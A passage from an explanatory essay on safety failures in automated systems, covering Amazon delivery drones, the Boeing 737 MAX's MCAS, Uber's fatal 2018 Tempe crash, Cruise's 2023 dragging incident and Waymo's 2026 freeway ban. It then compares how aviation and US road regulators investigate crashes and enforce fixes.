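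According to DroneDJ, Amazon said its own review had found no fault in the drones or their supporting technology, and it added more visual checks for cranes. That conclusion is hard to accept unless the drones were never meant to notice a crane in cruise. If so, their safety depended on no crane going up between inspections. The second strike is more worrying because the loss of one drone did not stop the next from flying the same way. The pilots' association AOPA told the FAA that the two crashes indicated a systemic problem.

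Seven weeks later, an MK30 clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's garden in Waco, Texas, and then landed safely. The FAA looked into it, but the NTSB classed it as a "non-action event", according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. On 20 November 2026, another Amazon drone hit a fibre-optic cable while taking off after a delivery in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. It also struck a garage and got tangled in power lines (Gil, 2026, *Amazon's Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation*). The FAA is investigating. The causes may differ, but a full investigation of the Waco incident could have shown whether the drones can detect thin cables when taking off from gardens.

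### The Boeing 737 MAX: a wrong rating at the start

Unlike the drones, the 737 MAX had gone through aviation's full certification process. Two of the aircraft crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, a faulty reading from one sensor on the nose activated a software function called MCAS, which repeatedly moved the tail surface to push the nose down until the pilots lost control.

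Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds. According to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020), a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic. Indonesia's investigators found that the lower rating meant Boeing did not have to do a detailed fault analysis of MCAS, and that Boeing let it rely on one sensor although the aircraft had two. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but did not change the rating.

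The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments. It thought that FAA specialists would probably have asked for more scrutiny if they had known the details. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

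Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind crews of an existing emergency procedure. That December, the agency estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The Ethiopian crash followed in March. Authorities then grounded the fleet, for 20 months in the United States. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors, acts only once per event and cannot overpower the pilots. In 2020, Congress tightened the rules on delegating safety checks to manufacturers.

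### Tempe, 2018: a second's delay

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each change erased the record of her movement, so the software kept failing to predict that she would cross the car's path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings.

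The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second before responding. Uber had built in the delay to prevent sudden braking for false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to act instead. She had been watching a television programme on her phone. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

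Neither Uber nor the state had produced evidence that might have exposed this. Uber's test division had no formal safety plan, and a few months earlier it had cut the crew from two people to one. Arizona required little before testing on public roads. The NTSB blamed the driver's inattention first, then Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, among other factors. Uber then removed the delay, kept Volvo's braking on and went back to two people per car. The NTSB also recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit safety assessments before testing and evaluate them. NHTSA did not make this compulsory and relies on crash reports instead.

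### San Francisco, 2023: what Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled over, as it was designed to do after some collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired, found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. Pulling over is normally the safe choice for a car, but here it caused further serious injuries.

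Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. When they met regulators, they played a video without describing the dragging, and a poor internet connection interrupted the video at some meetings. The company's first written report to NHTSA did not mention the dragging either. Later that month the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it judged that the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software. In 2024 it admitted to submitting a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine, in addition to a $1.5 million civil penalty from NHTSA. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

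The NTSB did not investigate this crash, so the fullest public account comes from a law firm that Cruise hired. The firm severely criticised Cruise's leadership, but a company chooses what such a review covers and whether to publish it.

### Waymo, 2026: closed lanes

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because some had driven past ramp closures into freeway construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). On 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On Interstate 280, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and repeated entries into construction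 zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on Route 101. It paused freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered the service (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It then filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Both cover all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). At the end of November, Waymo had no final fix for the closed lanes.

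Waymo's crash statistics could not have revealed that its cars were entering road closures. They count only crashes, and their human benchmark leaves out freeways. Any one car also rarely encounters a road crew behind cones, so a company could drive for a long time without hitting a worker even if its cars often entered closures. Police and other drivers noticed the cars first. These incidents do not contradict Waymo's low injury rate, but that rate is weak evidence about a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone.

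### How a lesson reaches other vehicles

Aviation has a more complete system than the self-driving car industry for sharing what investigators learn. ICAO's rules call for an investigating body independent of the regulator, because the regulator may have made a mistake, as the Swiss regulator did over the rope.

| | Airliners | US self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | An independent agency, after every accident | NHTSA, which is also the regulator; the NTSB in a few cases; the company |
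| What operators must report | Accidents and listed failures, even if nobody is hurt | Crashes above set thresholds |
| What makes a fix compulsory | An airworthiness directive; aircraft may not fly without the fix | A recall; the maker must provide a free remedy |
| Who approves the fix | The regulator, before use | Nobody in advance; NHTSA can investigate again |

An airworthiness directive applies to every aircraft of the type, and other countries usually adopt it. Investigators' recommendations are not binding, but regulators normally have to answer them in public, which is why the Swiss admission is on record. A recall of road vehicles binds only one manufacturer, and after the Tempe crash no rule required other companies to check whether their own software discarded a pedestrian's track.

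Delivery drones get less of this protection than airliners. The NTSB did not investigate the Waco incident, and most harmless failures fall below the US thresholds for reporting drone accidents. In the EU, a drone that needs neither a certificate nor a declaration falls under the reporting law only if someone dies or is seriously hurt, or if a crewed aircraft is involved.

### Do software updates make correction faster?

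Software updates reach a robotaxi fleet faster than recalls reach ordinary cars, because many owners never take their cars in for repair. Boeing's fix for MCAS on the 737 MAX was also mostly software, but it took about two years from the first crash to approval.

Working out what to change is usually the slowest part of correcting a fault. Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again five months after the June recall. In late 2025, Austin's school district reported that Waymos had continued to pass stopped school buses illegally after the company said it had updated their software. Updates can also add faults. In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 drones crashed at an Oregon test range because of false altitude readings during trials of a software upgrade. Keeping Waymo's cars off freeways was a cruder correction than new software, but it removed the hazard at once, as grounding a fleet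 does in aviation.

Each update also makes the earlier approval less reliable, because the regulator approved a different version of the vehicle. In aviation, a maker must get the regulator's approval for a major change before the aircraft flies with it. A UN rule on car software requires manufacturers to check whether an update affects an approved feature, and to go back to the authority if it does. US federal law has no such step because regulators never approved the driving software. The MCAS case shows that the aviation procedure works only if the maker judges the change correctly. Boeing made MCAS much stronger but treated the old rating as though it still applied.

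### Recurring faults, and the limits of single cases

In several of these cases, the emergency response itself did harm. The Zurich drone stopped its motors because two sensors disagreed, the Cruise car pulled over with a woman beneath it, and the Predator's pilot cut the link to an aircraft that needed help from the ground. Engineers tend to test whether a backup starts, and less often whether it is the right response to every situation that could trigger it.

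Engineers also counted on people to react faster or pay closer attention than they did. Boeing expected pilots to respond within four seconds, and Uber expected a driver to watch an empty road for hours. An assurance argument that relies on a remote supervisor therefore needs measured reaction times.

Most of the cases also had an earlier warning. In July 2004 the engine of a similar aircraft flown for the US Coast Guard stopped after a change of console, and the crew restarted it. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS activated wrongly on the same aircraft, and the crew saved the flight by switching off the electric trim. People treated both problems as solved because nothing worse had happened.

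These warnings are much easier to recognize after a crash. The border agency's consoles froze at least nine times, and only one of those faults led to a crash. An engineer who treated every anomaly as a possible disaster would ground every aircraft, and the investigation reports do not give the number of similar anomalies that caused no accident.

Investigators' choices also shape the lessons drawn from a crash. The first line of the NTSB's findings on Nogales and Tempe suggests that the operators were careless, but the rest points to the organisations that put them there. Prosecutors charged the driver in Tempe but not Uber. Repairs can also fit the last crash too closely, as the new power circuit did in Zurich. A near miss gets less attention than a death, although the difference may be luck. The Zurich drone landed 50 metres from a group of children, and its faults would have been the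 same if it had landed among them.
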